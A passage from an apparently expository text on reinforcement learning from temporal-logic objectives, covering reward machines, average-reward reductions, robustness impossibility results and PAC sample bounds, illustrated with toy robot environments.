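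Before arriving, the run had not visited any state of a true accepting simple component, so its next transition is new and turns the flag on if it was off. From then on, π′ takes a single fixed action in each state it visits, so E never contains a transition for any other action there. Listed components prescribe only actions that appear in E, so in these states they can prescribe only the action π′ takes, and the flag stays on. With probability 1, the run eventually settles into one component of the true product and takes all of its transitions. The states of this component are then in a listed component, and every further step earns reward 1.

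The switch to prescribed actions is necessary because a policy might satisfy the objective while moving between several components, and the machine would give it no lasting reward.

### Optimal and near-optimal policies

Faithfulness now follows in one line. Let π be any reward-optimal policy and σ any other policy. The second lemma gives a policy σ′ that matches σ, and

sat(σ) ≤ reward(σ′) ≤ reward(π) ≤ sat(π).

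Therefore, no policy σ can have a higher satisfaction probability than π. The two lemmas also imply that the highest attainable reward equals the highest attainable satisfaction probability. Both are 0.9 in the example with the two docks.

The same argument covers near-optimal policies. If reward(π) is within δ of the best possible reward, then

sat(σ) ≤ reward(σ′) ≤ reward(π) + δ ≤ sat(π) + δ,

so the satisfaction probability of π is also within δ of the best. This holds with the same δ for every P, so the translation is robust as well as faithful. (The theorem of Alur and colleagues against robust reductions concerns discounted reward.) A policy with a limit average of 0.85 in the two-dock example, for instance, satisfies the objective with probability at least 0.85.

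### A successful policy without lasting reward

The inequality reward(π) ≤ sat(π) can be as loose as possible. In the environment with only the hall and the dock, suppose the robot waits for one step in the hall before each trip. It visits the dock every three steps, so it satisfies G F charger with probability 1. Its first three moves are new and earn nothing. In step 4 it waits again, which earns 1 but turns the flag off for good, so its total reward over the infinite run is 1 and its limit average is 0.

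| Policy | Satisfies G F charger | Average if every accepting component earns reward | Average with known support | Average with the general machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuttle without waiting | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait once, then shuttle | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait once before every trip | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Faithfulness permits this, but as a result limit-average reward is a poor measure of how good an arbitrary policy is. A policy with a low value may fail at the task, or it may succeed in a way that the list doesn't prescribe.

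The third row shows that the two machines can also differ on harmless detours. The machine for a known support has the component on its list from the start, so a single wait sends it to ⊥. The general machine has no component to deviate from until the robot completes a round trip.

### The size of the machine

With a known support, the machine has one internal state more than the automaton. The general machine is exponentially larger because it needs a separate internal state for every possible set E. A product transition consists of a state of the environment, a state of the automaton, an action and a next state of the environment, which together determine the automaton's next state. The number of conceivable transitions is therefore N = |S|² · |A| · |Q|, where Q is the set of automaton states, and the machine has

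2 · |Q| · 2ᴺ

internal states. For the car, with two environment states, two actions and three automaton states, N is 24. The general machine has about 100 million internal states, while the machine for the known support has four.

A program can store E with one bit for each conceivable transition instead of writing out all of these states. This takes 24 bits for the car and 120,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes, for an environment with 100 states, four actions and a three-state automaton. The program can compute the list for the current E whenever a new transition occurs, which happens at most N times in a run.

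Le and colleagues say it is unclear whether a list covering all states in accepting simple components can be computed in polynomial time, so they give another way to choose the list in an appendix. Standard graph algorithms find the largest accepting end components in polynomial time, and the designer extracts one simple component from each. An agent that enters a large component may have to move to the simple one inside it, but it can do this with probability 1.

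The greater difficulty is for the learner, since an algorithm that treats the machine's memory as part of the state has to learn separate values for the same situation under different records E. The car's product with the automaton has five reachable states. With the general machine, it has 36 reachable combinations, because the car can make its first laps and turns in different orders or skip some of them. This number grows quickly in larger environments.

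Palasamudram and colleagues criticise the approach for lacking an implementation. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, classify its accompanying learning algorithm as model-based, meaning that it estimates the transition probabilities. They point out that such methods store a number for every combination of state, action and next state, which they consider prohibitive for large products. The reward machine also stores one bit for each of these combinations.

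It is not known whether the general translation has to be this large. Le and colleagues compare its exponential size with the size of the automaton, which is enough when the support is known, and conjecture that "this size is minimal". They give no proof, and it is unclear which of the two sizes they mean.

For a known support, the conjecture could hold only in the worst case. In the environment with just the hall and the dock, a reward of 1 for each move to the dock is faithful and needs one internal state, whereas a Rabin automaton for "infinitely often" needs two. For an unknown support, a proof of minimality would have to show that a coarser record than the full set of transitions is never enough.

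### What the machine reads

No single label-only machine works for "infinitely often b" in every environment. The theorem is consistent with this result because the general machine is built for a particular set of environment states, and its memory grows with the environment. The general machine also takes individual states as input and doesn't reward the frequency of b.

The earlier example offered a choice between a loop in which b is true once every 100 steps and a gamble with equal chances of b at every step and b never again. If the loop has 100 states, every transition in the first round is new, so the machine gives no reward. From then on, the loop counts as an accepting simple component, and the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step, whether or not b is true. The loop's average reward is 0.9 after 1,000 steps and tends to 1, while the gamble has an expected limit average of 0.5.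 With one b every 10,000 steps, the rewards would start later, but the loop's average would still tend to 1.

The general machine also differs slightly from the definition that Alur and colleagues used for their question. Its update rule has to read the agent's action, because E records which action led to each transition. In their definition, the update rule reads only the new state, though the reward rule reads the action. The designer can remove the difference by including the last action in the environment's state, which changes the environment but requires no knowledge of P.

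### Can reward machines express infinite-horizon objectives?

Some authors describe reward machines as limited to finite behaviour. Shao's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025), states that they "cannot express specifications over an infinite sequence" and are equivalent to regular expressions, which describe sets of finite sequences. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) likewise treats ordinary reward machines as a finite-horizon formalism and proposes an extension to infinite behaviour. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) more cautiously describes reward machines as subsuming regular expressions and LTL over finite sequences, which leaves room for them to express more.

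The claim in the thesis does not hold in general. The two-state machine for G ¬fallen is a counterexample, because the objective concerns the entire infinite run and the machine's limit-average reward equals the satisfaction probability for every policy. The general machine gives a faithful reward for every ω-regular objective, although that reward can be lower than the satisfaction probability.

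The claim is understandable if the machine stops at the end of a task. In the example in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, the machine ends the run with a reward of 1 once the agent has reached three objects in the right order. Success then depends on a finite sequence, and finite automata recognise exactly the sets of finite sequences that regular expressions describe. But the definition of a reward machine does not require it to stop. Unlike an ω-automaton, a reward machine has no acceptance condition, but the limit average can serve as one.

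Shao uses discounted reward, which can't do this. Discounted reward also fails for F charger, which a finite prefix can show to be true, so its failures aren't limited to objectives that depend on the whole infinite sequence.

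## Average reward when no early mistake is fatal

The general reward machine handles every ω-regular objective, but it has to record every transition that has occurred. Kazemi and colleagues use a reward machine with no more states than the automaton for the objective. To do this, they restrict the objectives and the environments so that an agent can always recover from a bad start. They also want the agent to learn in one uninterrupted run, because a robot working in a real building often can't return to its initial state by calling reset(), as the learner in earlier sections could. They presented the construction in 2022, in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, and extended it in 2026.

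### Objectives that no beginning can spoil

An objective is an absolute liveness objective if some label sequence satisfies it and adding any finite sequence to the front of a satisfying sequence gives another satisfying sequence. An LTL formula φ has this property exactly when it is satisfiable and equivalent to F φ. F charger, G F charger and F G charger qualify. G ¬fallen doesn't, because adding a fall to the start of a satisfying sequence makes it violate the formula.

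Ordinary liveness is weaker, requiring only that every finite beginning has some acceptable continuation, which may depend on the beginning. Kazemi and colleagues give the example a ∨ F b ("a now, or b eventually"). A sequence that starts with a and never contains b is acceptable, but adding a step with neither a nor b at the start makes it unacceptable.

They also prove a test for objectives given as deterministic Büchi automata. The objective is absolute liveness exactly when the automaton, started from any reachable state, accepts every sequence it accepts from its initial state. Combining absolute liveness objectives with "or" always preserves the property, and combining them with "and" preserves it unless the result is unsatisfiable.

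Removing the beginning of a run can make F charger false, because the only visit to the charger may come early. Adding or removing a finite beginning doesn't change whether a run satisfies a prefix-independent objective, such as G F charger or F G charger. Kazemi and colleagues call satisfiable objectives of this kind fairness objectives.

### Why satisfaction is all or nothing

An environment is communicating if the agent can get from every state to every other state under some policy. The delivery robot's world isn't communicating, because the robot can't leave the stairwell. It becomes communicating if someone always carries the robot back to the hall. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Yu and Sutton, 2024) describes a way to check this. An environment is communicating if an agent that chooses among all actions at random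 keeps returning to every state. The result depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability under P.

For an absolute liveness objective in a communicating environment, the maximum satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1. Suppose some policy succeeds with positive probability. Then for some n and ε > 0, the agent can start from s₀ and reach an accepting end component of the product within n steps with probability ε. If an attempt fails, the agent returns to s₀ and tries again, ignoring the earlier labels. The probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to 0, so with probability 1 some attempt succeeds. The full label sequence is then a finite prefix from the failed attempts followed by a sequence that satisfies the objective, so by absolute liveness the whole sequence satisfies it too.

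The robot's shortcut, for instance, ends in the stairwell one time in ten. If someone carries the robot back after each fall, it reaches the dock with probability 1, after 1.11 attempts on average. In the choice between the quick and the slow action, a way back from the dead end would let the agent repeat the quick action until it worked, so it would never have to choose between a 90% chance of success and certainty.

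The older ζ construction therefore has no threshold for these objectives and environments, because every policy is optimal when the best probability is 0. The new reduction adds the ability to learn without restarts.

### Learning average rewards in a single run

Kazemi and colleagues use Differential Q-learning, an algorithm from Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*. It is model-free, meaning that it doesn't estimate transition probabilities. It keeps a value Q(s, a) for each state and action, along with one number r̄ that estimates the best attainable average reward. After action a leads from s to s′ with reward R, it computes

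δ = R − r̄ + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and then adds αδ to Q(s, a) and ηαδ to r̄, where α is a step size and η a positive constant. Instead of discounting the next state's value, as ordinary Q-learning does, the algorithm subtracts r̄ from each reward.

A single r̄ only makes sense if the best average is the same from every state. In the robot's original world, with a reward of 1 for each step at the dock, the best average is 1 from the hall and 0 from the stairwell. An agent that fell during training would also never return to the hall, so it couldn't learn what to do there. A communicating environment avoids both problems.

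The convergence theorem further requires that the step sizes shrink suitably and that the agent keep updating every state–action pair, with none updated disproportionately rarely. It also assumes that the correct values are unique up to adding the same constant to all of them. This can fail in simple cases. If a robot earns 1 per step at either of two docks and 0 for the one-step walk between them, the values of the docks can differ by any amount from −1 to 1.

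Kazemi and colleagues list uniqueness among the algorithm's requirements, but their construction doesn't ensure it. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (Wan and Sutton, 2022) proves convergence without uniqueness, and Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024) give a fuller proof.

### The automaton can get stuck when the agent isn't

The algorithm runs on the product of the environment and the automaton, which may not be communicating even if the environment is. For F G charger, a suitable automaton lets the robot declare that it will stay at the charger from now on. If the robot declares this and then leaves for the hall, the automaton enters a dead state. The robot can still easily return to the charger and stay there, but the automaton will never accept the run. Without restarts, the robot can learn nothing useful after one premature declaration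 during training.

Kazemi and colleagues give the example (F G a) ∨ (F G ¬a), whose automaton has one accepting state for each half of the formula and no path between them. Even the automaton for F charger can't return to "not yet visited" after a visit. Le and colleagues point out that the general translation's products generally aren't communicating either, as with the petrol station, where the visit count can't go down.

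### A reset for the automaton

The solution is to give the agent an extra action that returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the environment as it is. The rewards are:

- 1 for an accepting transition of the automaton
- c for a reset, where c is a negative number
- 0 for everything else

The resulting product is communicating because, from any pair (s, q), the agent can travel to s₀ in the environment and reset the automaton. This brings it to the initial product state, from which it can reach every other product state.

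Resets don't change the objective as long as the agent uses only finitely many. After the last reset, the automaton reads the rest of the run as though it were a new one. If it accepts the rest, absolute liveness guarantees that the complete run also satisfies the objective. Kazemi and colleagues' augmented automaton accepts a run if it has infinitely many accepting transitions and finitely many resets, and so recognises exactly the original objective. This wouldn't work for G ¬fallen, which isn't absolutely live, because a reset would erase the record of a fall.

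A reset takes one step, during which nothing happens in the environment, so this is a step-wise sampling-based reduction rather than a specification translation. The learning program doesn't have to build the product in advance, because it can track the states of the environment and the automaton at the same time.

Kazemi and colleagues also add "hard resets" to speed up learning. If the automaton enters a state from which it cannot reach an accepting transition, it automatically returns to its initial state and the agent incurs the penalty c.

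### Why the optimal policy succeeds

The proof considers deterministic memoryless policies on the product. A policy that never resets has an average reward of at least 0, so the optimal average can't be negative. Now suppose a policy resets forever, with resets making up a fraction f of its steps in the long run. Its other steps earn at most 1 each, so its average is at most

f · c + (1 − f),

which is negative if c < −1/f. There are finitely many policies of this kind. If f_min is the smallest reset frequency among those that reset forever, any c below −1/f_min ensures that an optimal policy eventually stops resetting.

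If the optimal average is 0, no policy can keep making accepting transitions without also resetting forever. The highest probability of satisfying the objective is then 0, so every policy is optimal for it.

If the optimal average is positive, the policy must earn this average in every part of the product where it can settle. Otherwise, it could do better by moving from a worse part to a better one, since the product is communicating and the finitely many steps needed to move don't affect the average. Every such part therefore contains an accepting transition, so the automaton accepts what follows the last reset, and the policy satisfies the objective with probability 1.

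This result depends on the restriction to memoryless policies. Suppose the robot stays at the dock for one step, leaves, resets and returns, then stays for two steps, then three, and so on. The interruptions become so rare that its average reward tends to 1, the highest possible value, whatever c is. But the robot keeps leaving the dock, so it doesn't satisfy F G charger. The reduction therefore isn't faithful by the definition used so far, which covers all policies. This counterexample doesn't affect Q-learning, which produces only memoryless policies on the product.

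### The penalty depends on P

The threshold for c depends on how rarely a policy can reset, which depends on the unknown transition probabilities. A variant of the robot's world shows that no fixed c is safe. The objective is (F G charger) ∨ (G F depot), which means parking at the charger for good or visiting a depot infinitely often. The robot can reach either place from the hall in one step, but the floor at the dock slopes, so a parked robot slides back into the hall with probability ε at each step.

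Shuttling between hall and depot satisfies the objective with probability 1. It produces an accepting transition every second step, so its average reward is 0.5. The alternative is to park, reset the automaton after each slide and park again. This policy has satisfaction probability 0. Each round lasts 1/ε + 2 steps on average, including one for the reset and one for the return to the dock. All steps at the dock are accepting except the first, in which the robot declares that it will stay. The average reward is therefore

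(1/ε − 1 + c) / (1/ε + 2).

| ε | Average for parking at c = −100 | Average for parking at c = −1,000 | Shuttling is better if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.010 | −8.83 | −48 |
| 0.001 | 0.897 | −0.001 | −498 |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.900 | −4,998 |

As ε shrinks, the required penalty grows without limit. The ζ construction ranks the two policies correctly for every ζ, although the difference can be small. For ε = 0.001 and ζ = 0.5, it gives shuttling a value of 1 and parking a value of 0.998. The new reduction therefore removes the need for restarts but adds a parameter with an unknown threshold, in a setting where ζ had no threshold.

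### Environments with a temporary first phase

The reduction also works in weakly communicating environments, which need not be communicating. Such an environment has one set of states that the agent can't leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. The agent may start outside this set, but it eventually enters it under every policy. According to Wan and Sutton, this is the most general class of MDPs that an algorithm can solve from a single run.

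For these environments, Kazemi and colleagues require a fairness objective. Suppose a robot starts in a delivery van that has a charger, but soon has to leave for a building that has none, and never returns. Whether it satisfies F charger depends on what it does in the van. No algorithm can reliably learn what to do there from a single run, because the robot visits the van's states only finitely often. A fairness objective avoids this problem because it depends only on what happens after the robot has left the van.

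The original robot world is not even weakly communicating, because the robot can't leave the stairwell once it has fallen, but it can avoid the stairwell by waiting in the hall forever.

A further extension of the method looks for a policy that maximises a second average reward among those that maximise the satisfaction probability.

### Experiments with and without restarts

Kazemi and colleagues tested the reduction with hard resets on ten communicating environments of 4 to 2,592 states. They compared it with Q-learning on the ζ construction and on the scheme with two discount factors.

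In the first experiment, no method could restart the environment. Each method was trained on each benchmark with 200 random combinations of parameters, for 10 million steps per combination. On many benchmarks, every combination for the older methods produced a policy with satisfaction probability 0. On every benchmark, at least one combination for the new method reached probability 1, so suitable settings exist, but a user would still have to find them.

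The second experiment allowed the older methods to restart, while the new one still learned in a single run. Kazemi and colleagues tuned all parameters by hand for speed and used a model checker, a program that computes satisfaction probabilities from the known model, to confirm that the learned policies were optimal. These are some of the training times in seconds, averaged over five runs:

| Benchmark | Product states | New method, no restarts | ζ construction, with restarts | Two discount factors, with restarts |
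|---|---|---|---|---|
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Across the ten benchmarks, the new method was fastest on three, tied on one, and slower than both other methods on three, including the two with the largest products. It is competitive when the other methods can restart, but not generally faster.

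A small penalty often works in practice. Setting c = −1 was enough on eight benchmarks, while doublegrid used −2 and adverse −150. But the tuning relied on a model checker with access to P, which a learner in an unknown environment wouldn't have.

### What "eventually" does to an objective

The reduction excludes safety objectives such as G ¬fallen and reach-avoid objectives such as (¬fallen) U charger, which requires the robot to reach the charger without falling first. The general machine covers both. Kazemi and colleagues note that F φ is an absolute liveness objective for any satisfiable φ, so a designer can always put "eventually" in front of an excluded formula. This can change its meaning considerably:

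| Original objective | Meaning after adding "eventually" |
|---|---|
| Never fall | Fall only finitely often |
| Reach the charger without falling first | Reach the charger |
| Visit the petrol station exactly once | Visit it at least once, but only finitely often |
| Visit the charger infinitely often | Unchanged |

In the reach-avoid case, the condition about falling has no effect. (¬fallen) U charger is true at the moment the robot arrives at the charger, whatever happened earlier, so F((¬fallen) U charger) is equivalent to F charger.

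For safety, the weaker version may be acceptable if falls do little harm and the designer cares only about behaviour after training. An agent that learns by trial and error in a single run may well fall a few times anyway. But a finite number of falls doesn't lower the final policy's average reward either. If someone carries the robot back after each fall, taking the shortcut until it works and then parking has the same average reward as taking the detour and parking, even though the first attempt at the shortcut causes a fall 10% of the time.

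The weaker objective, F G ¬fallen, also doesn't distinguish between policies when every way of doing the job carries a risk of repeated falls. If the robot can't avoid falling again and again, every policy satisfies the objective with probability 0, so falling once a year is rated the same as falling every hour.

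## Why near-optimality and sample bounds do not carry over

Faithfulness covers only exactly optimal policies, but a learner must use a slightly wrong estimate of the transition probabilities P. Under discounted reward, a small error in P changes a policy's value only slightly, but under safety, reachability and limit-average objectives, an arbitrarily small error can make the worst policy look like the best.

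### Two platforms

Suppose a robot stands on a platform and must never fall, so its objective is G ¬fallen. It can stay or cross to a second platform, from which it can't return. On one of the platforms the robot never falls, and on the other it falls with probability δ at each step.

If the first platform is the safe one, staying satisfies the objective with probability 1 and crossing with probability 0. If the second is safe, these probabilities are reversed. This is true for every δ above 0, because a robot that takes a small risk forever is certain to fall eventually. With discounting, the difference is much smaller. If a fall has a reward of −1 and γ is 0.9, standing on a platform with risk δ is worth −δ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)):

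| Risk of falling per step (δ) | Average steps before the fall | Probability of never falling | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | −0.092 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0 | −0.0099 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0 | −0.00001 |
| 0 | no fall | 1 | 0 |

Alur and colleagues formalize this contrast by defining robustness. Two environments are δ-close if they have the same states, actions, initial state and labels, and no transition probability differs by more than δ. A specification is robust if, for every environment and every ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that any policy that is optimal in a δ-close environment is ε-optimal in the original one (its value is within ε of the best).

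Discounted reward is robust. To see why, simulate the same policy in two δ-close environments and draw the next states so that they agree as often as possible. At each step, the two runs separate with probability at most d = |S|δ/2, so they have separated within t steps with probability at most td. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's two values differ by at most

d · (1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = d/(1 − γ)².

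A policy that is optimal in one environment is therefore within 2d/(1 − γ)² of the optimal value in the other. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.0001, the gap is at most 0.02, while the highest possible value is 10.

### A jump that is almost always fatal

To show that safety isn't robust, Alur and colleagues adapt an example from a 2017 paper by Michael Littman and colleagues. In the robot's case, the second platform is gone, and the robot can either stay on the first or jump. In the environment M₀, the platform is perfectly safe and every jump ends in a fall. In M_δ, the robot slips off the platform with probability δ at each step, and a jump lands on a permanently safe ledge with probability δ.

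In M₀, the robot should stay. In M_δ, staying forever satisfies the objective with probability 0, while jumping at once satisfies it with probability δ. Waiting k steps before jumping lowers this to δ(1 − δ)ᵏ, so the only optimal policy is to jump immediately. With δ = 0.001, the robot then falls immediately 99.9% of the time, although staying would have kept it on the platform for 1,000 steps on average. In M₀, the robot is certain to fall under the same policy.

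The two environments are δ-close for arbitrarily small δ, so a learner that computes the optimal policy for its estimated model can fail if the estimate has any error, however small. Limit-average reward isn't robust either, because under the two-state reward machine for safety it equals the probability of never falling.

### No robust reduction to a robust target

Alur and colleagues proved that step-wise sampling-based reductions can't translate safety into discounted reward in a way that gains the robustness of discounting. These reductions may alter the environment but use at most one real transition for each simulated one.

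A reduction is robust if, for every environment and every ε > 0, there is an ε′ > 0 such that the map f turns every ε′-optimal policy of the new task into an ε-optimal policy of the original one. A robust reduction is also faithful, because an exactly optimal policy of the new task is ε′-optimal for every ε′ > 0, so f maps it to a policy that is ε-optimal for every ε > 0, and therefore optimal.

The theorem is that no step-wise reduction from safety is robust if its target is a robust specification for which an optimal policy always exists. Suppose there were one, and apply it to M₀ and M_δ. The two environments differ only in P, which is not an input to the reduction, so it produces the same reward, map f and simulation rules for both. Since each simulated transition uses at most one real transition, the altered environments are also δ-close.

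Because the reduction is robust, there is an ε′ such that every ε′-optimal policy in the altered M₀ maps to a policy that, with probability at least 1/2, never falls in M₀. Because the target is robust, an optimal policy in the altered M_δ is ε′-optimal in the altered M₀ once δ is small enough. The image of this policy must therefore have probability at least 1/2 of never falling in M₀. But the reduction is faithful, so the image must be optimal in M_δ. It therefore jumps at once and falls with certainty in M₀, which is a contradiction.

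If the reduction leaves the environment unchanged, discounting fails in M₀ alone, even for a designer who knows P. A policy that stays on the platform for 100 steps and then jumps loses 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, compared with staying forever. This policy is almost optimal for the reward but never satisfies the objective. The same happens with any bounded rewards, because jumping later makes the loss smaller. A learner that considers only the finitely many deterministic memoryless policies avoids this problem, but how close to optimal it has to get depends on P.

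### Why the limit-average reduction escapes

The reward machine of Le and colleagues gives a robust reduction for every ω-regular objective, including safety. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the reduction is to limit-average reward, which isn't robust.

The jumping robot shows which step of the proof fails. Under this reward machine, the best policy in M_δ still jumps at once and has an average reward of δ. In M₀, jumping has an average reward of 0 and staying has an average of 1. An optimal policy for M_δ is therefore as bad as possible in M₀, however small δ is. The reduction loses nothing, but a learner that plans with a slightly wrong model has the same difficulty with the average reward as it had with the formula.

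### Discounted targets fail even for exact optimality

The theorem about robust reductions does not cover any reduction to discounted reward that is faithful but not robust, and the earlier impossibility proof for reachability covered only reductions that leave the environment unchanged. The following argument, which does not come from a published source, closes the remaining gap for step-wise reductions.

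Suppose some step-wise reduction from G ¬fallen to discounted reward is faithful. Its target is a finite environment with a fixed reward function and a fixed γ below 1. (If the target uses a reward machine or several discount factors, the constructions described earlier bring it into this form.)

For each δ, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal in the altered M_δ. There are only finitely many such policies, so one of them, σ, is optimal along a sequence of δ tending to 0. Along this sequence, the value of σ is at least that of every other memoryless policy. Discounted values are continuous in δ, so this inequality also holds at δ = 0, and σ is optimal in the altered M₀.

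Faithfulness then requires f(σ) to be optimal for safety in both M₀ and M_δ for some δ > 0. No policy is optimal in both, because an optimal policy never jumps in M₀ but jumps immediately in M_δ.

For example, with a reward of −1 for a fall and γ = 0.9, staying is worth more than jumping for every δ below about 0.24. With γ = 0.999, this limit drops to about 0.03. A larger γ narrows the range in which the reward is wrong but never removes it.

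The same argument works for reachability. In the earlier choice between the quick action (success probability p) and the slow one (success probability q per step), the optimal action also changes as soon as p drops below 1 and q rises above 0. Both arguments compare environments with different supports, so they don't apply to a designer who knows which transitions are possible.

### What is still open

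In their Open Problem 2, Alur and colleagues asked whether every LTL objective has a faithful step-wise reduction to rewards. The construction of Le and colleagues shows that every objective does for limit-average reward, but the argument above shows that some do not for discounted reward.

Open Problem 3 is to find a robust reduction from LTL to discounted reward that may take an unlimited number of real steps for each simulated one. Neither proof covers this case. For example, a simulator could offer a new action that takes the slow action and then waits until the agent leaves the waiting state. This action reaches the goal with probability 1 for every q above 0, so its transition probability is discontinuous at q = 0. However, each simulated step takes about 1/q real steps and never ends if q is 0. Alur and colleagues warn that such a reduction would be hard to simulate because a single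 step might take arbitrarily long.

The work of Alur and colleagues rules out faithful translations from reachability to discounted reward on the same environment, and robust step-wise reductions on an altered one. The argument above also rules out faithful step-wise reductions, but reductions with unlimited real steps remain possible. Palasamudram and colleagues therefore go further than the proofs when they write that Alur and colleagues' work rules out "any reduction". Chang and Bansal make only the narrower point that the threshold for a translation with a parameter depends on P.

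### No sample bound for safety

Alur and colleagues proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety objectives, even if the learner works directly on the formula instead of using rewards. The number of samples a PAC algorithm needs can depend on the size of the environment and the formula, the tolerance ε and the permitted probability of failure η, but not on P. Such algorithms do exist for discounted reward.

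The proof uses the two platforms to show that no policy can be ε-optimal in both environments if ε is below 1/2. If the first platform is safe, an ε-optimal policy must stay there forever with probability at least 1 − ε, because crossing leads to an eventual fall. If the first platform is risky, the same policy falls with probability at least 1 − ε, whereas crossing at once would avoid any fall.

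In their definition, the algorithm proposes a policy after every step, and over the infinite run at most N of these policies may fail to be ε-optimal. Suppose an algorithm keeps to this limit with probability at least 0.9. Let δ be small enough that the robot gets through the first 2N + 1 steps without a fall with probability at least 0.9. For N = 1,000,000, a δ of 5 × 10⁻⁸ is small enough.

In either environment, there is a probability of at least 0.8 that the limit holds and no fall occurs. More than half of the first 2N + 1 proposals are then right for the environment the robot is in. Without a fall, the algorithm's observations are the same as in a third environment where both platforms are safe. In that third environment, there would therefore be a probability of at least 0.8 that most of these proposals suit the first environment, and a probability of at least 0.8 that most suit the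 second. No policy suits both, so these two events exclude each other, and their probabilities can't add up to 1.6.

Limit-average reward has no PAC algorithm either, because the two-state reward machine for safety would turn it into a PAC algorithm for safety.

### Which formulas have a sample bound

Yang and colleagues, working on the same question at the same time, proved that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true. Their theorem classifies every LTL formula, whereas Alur and colleagues proved only that some safety objective has no PAC algorithm.

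The simplest case is reachability. An agent stands at a junction and wants to get home. One action takes it home with probability p, and the other takes it to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays at the junction. The agent doesn't know which action is which, so there are two possible environments, and in each, repeating the right action gets it home with probability 1.

The success probabilities of any policy in the two environments add up to 1. The agent eventually leaves the junction, and the action it takes at that moment is right in exactly one of them. For ε below 1/2, no policy is therefore ε-optimal in both. Until the agent has seen an exit from the junction, its samples tell it nothing about which environment it is in. After N samples, it has seen no exit with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case its policy is ε-optimal with probability at most 1/2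 in at least one of the environments. To keep the probability of failure at or below η, it needs (1 − p)ᴺ/2 ≤ η, or

N ≥ ln(2η) / ln(1 − p).

For η = 0.1, the learner needs at least 16 samples if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. No single N is enough for every p. This holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state.

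To cover other formulas, Yang and colleagues use what they call uncommittable words. One kind is a repeating label sequence that satisfies the formula, although after any repetition a certain continuation would violate it. For G F charger, an example is a sequence in which *charger* is true at every step, since it could become false for good at any time. The other kind violates the formula, but a different continuation could still satisfy it, as with a sequence for F charger in which *charger* has not yet been true.

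In the corresponding environment, the agent sees the repeating labels while it waits at the junction. One exit continues the repetition forever, and the other leads to the continuation that changes the outcome. The agent satisfies the formula exactly when it takes the correct exit, so the same lower bound applies.

Every formula that isn't finitary has an uncommittable word. The proof uses a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula. If no reachable accepting cycle has a path to a rejecting one, then whenever the formula is true, some finite prefix is enough to establish it. If no reachable rejecting cycle has a path to an accepting one, the same holds whenever the formula is false. A formula with both properties is finitary, so the automaton for any other formula has a path from an accepting cycle to a rejecting one or the reverse, and the labels along that path provide the uncommittable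 word.

For finitary formulas, an automaton can track the formula up to its horizon H and give a reward of 1 for success. An existing PAC algorithm for fixed-horizon tasks can then learn a policy from this reward. The number of samples grows polynomially with H and the size of the product MDP. However, the size of the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so even this bound can be very large.

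### Rare transitions in experiments

Yang and colleagues also tested how existing methods depend on p. They paired five reward schemes, including the ζ construction and the one with two discount factors, with three standard learning algorithms, and ran all 15 combinations on the junction and on a small grid with trap cells. At the junction, they varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For each setting, they repeated training many times and measured how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability.

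With enough samples, this share rose towards 1 in every setting, but at the junction the number of samples needed to reach a share of 0.9 increased steeply as p fell. They describe the increase as exponential. But p shrank by a constant factor from one setting to the next, so growth proportional to 1/p, as in the lower bound, would also look exponential on this scale. They drew the same conclusion from the grid results. A user who doesn't know p can't tell how far along its learning curve an algorithm is.

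### Continuity as a sufficient condition

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, proved that every uniformly continuous objective has a PAC algorithm, if only samples are counted and not computation. An objective here can be any bounded function that assigns a number to each run. It is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. If a program can compute the objective's values to any desired precision, the objective is uniformly continuous and a program can also compute H. The PAC algorithm then needs only a bounded amount of computation.

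The proof cuts off every run at H. If this changes values by at most ε/3, a policy within ε/3 of the best for the shortened task is within ε of the best for the original one. The shortened task has a fixed horizon, and a learner can treat the history so far as its state. The number of histories grows exponentially with H, so the theorem shows that a bound exists but does not give a practical one.

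A discounted reward machine satisfies the condition because late rewards hardly count. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon H is 66 steps. The scheme with two discount factors has a horizon of about 460,500 steps at its published settings of 0.99 and 0.99999. An LTL formula gives each run a value of 0 or 1, so with ε = 1/2 the condition requires that all runs with the same first H labels agree on the formula. This is the definition of a finitary formula, so for LTL the condition matches the earlier theorem exactly. For objectives in general, the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

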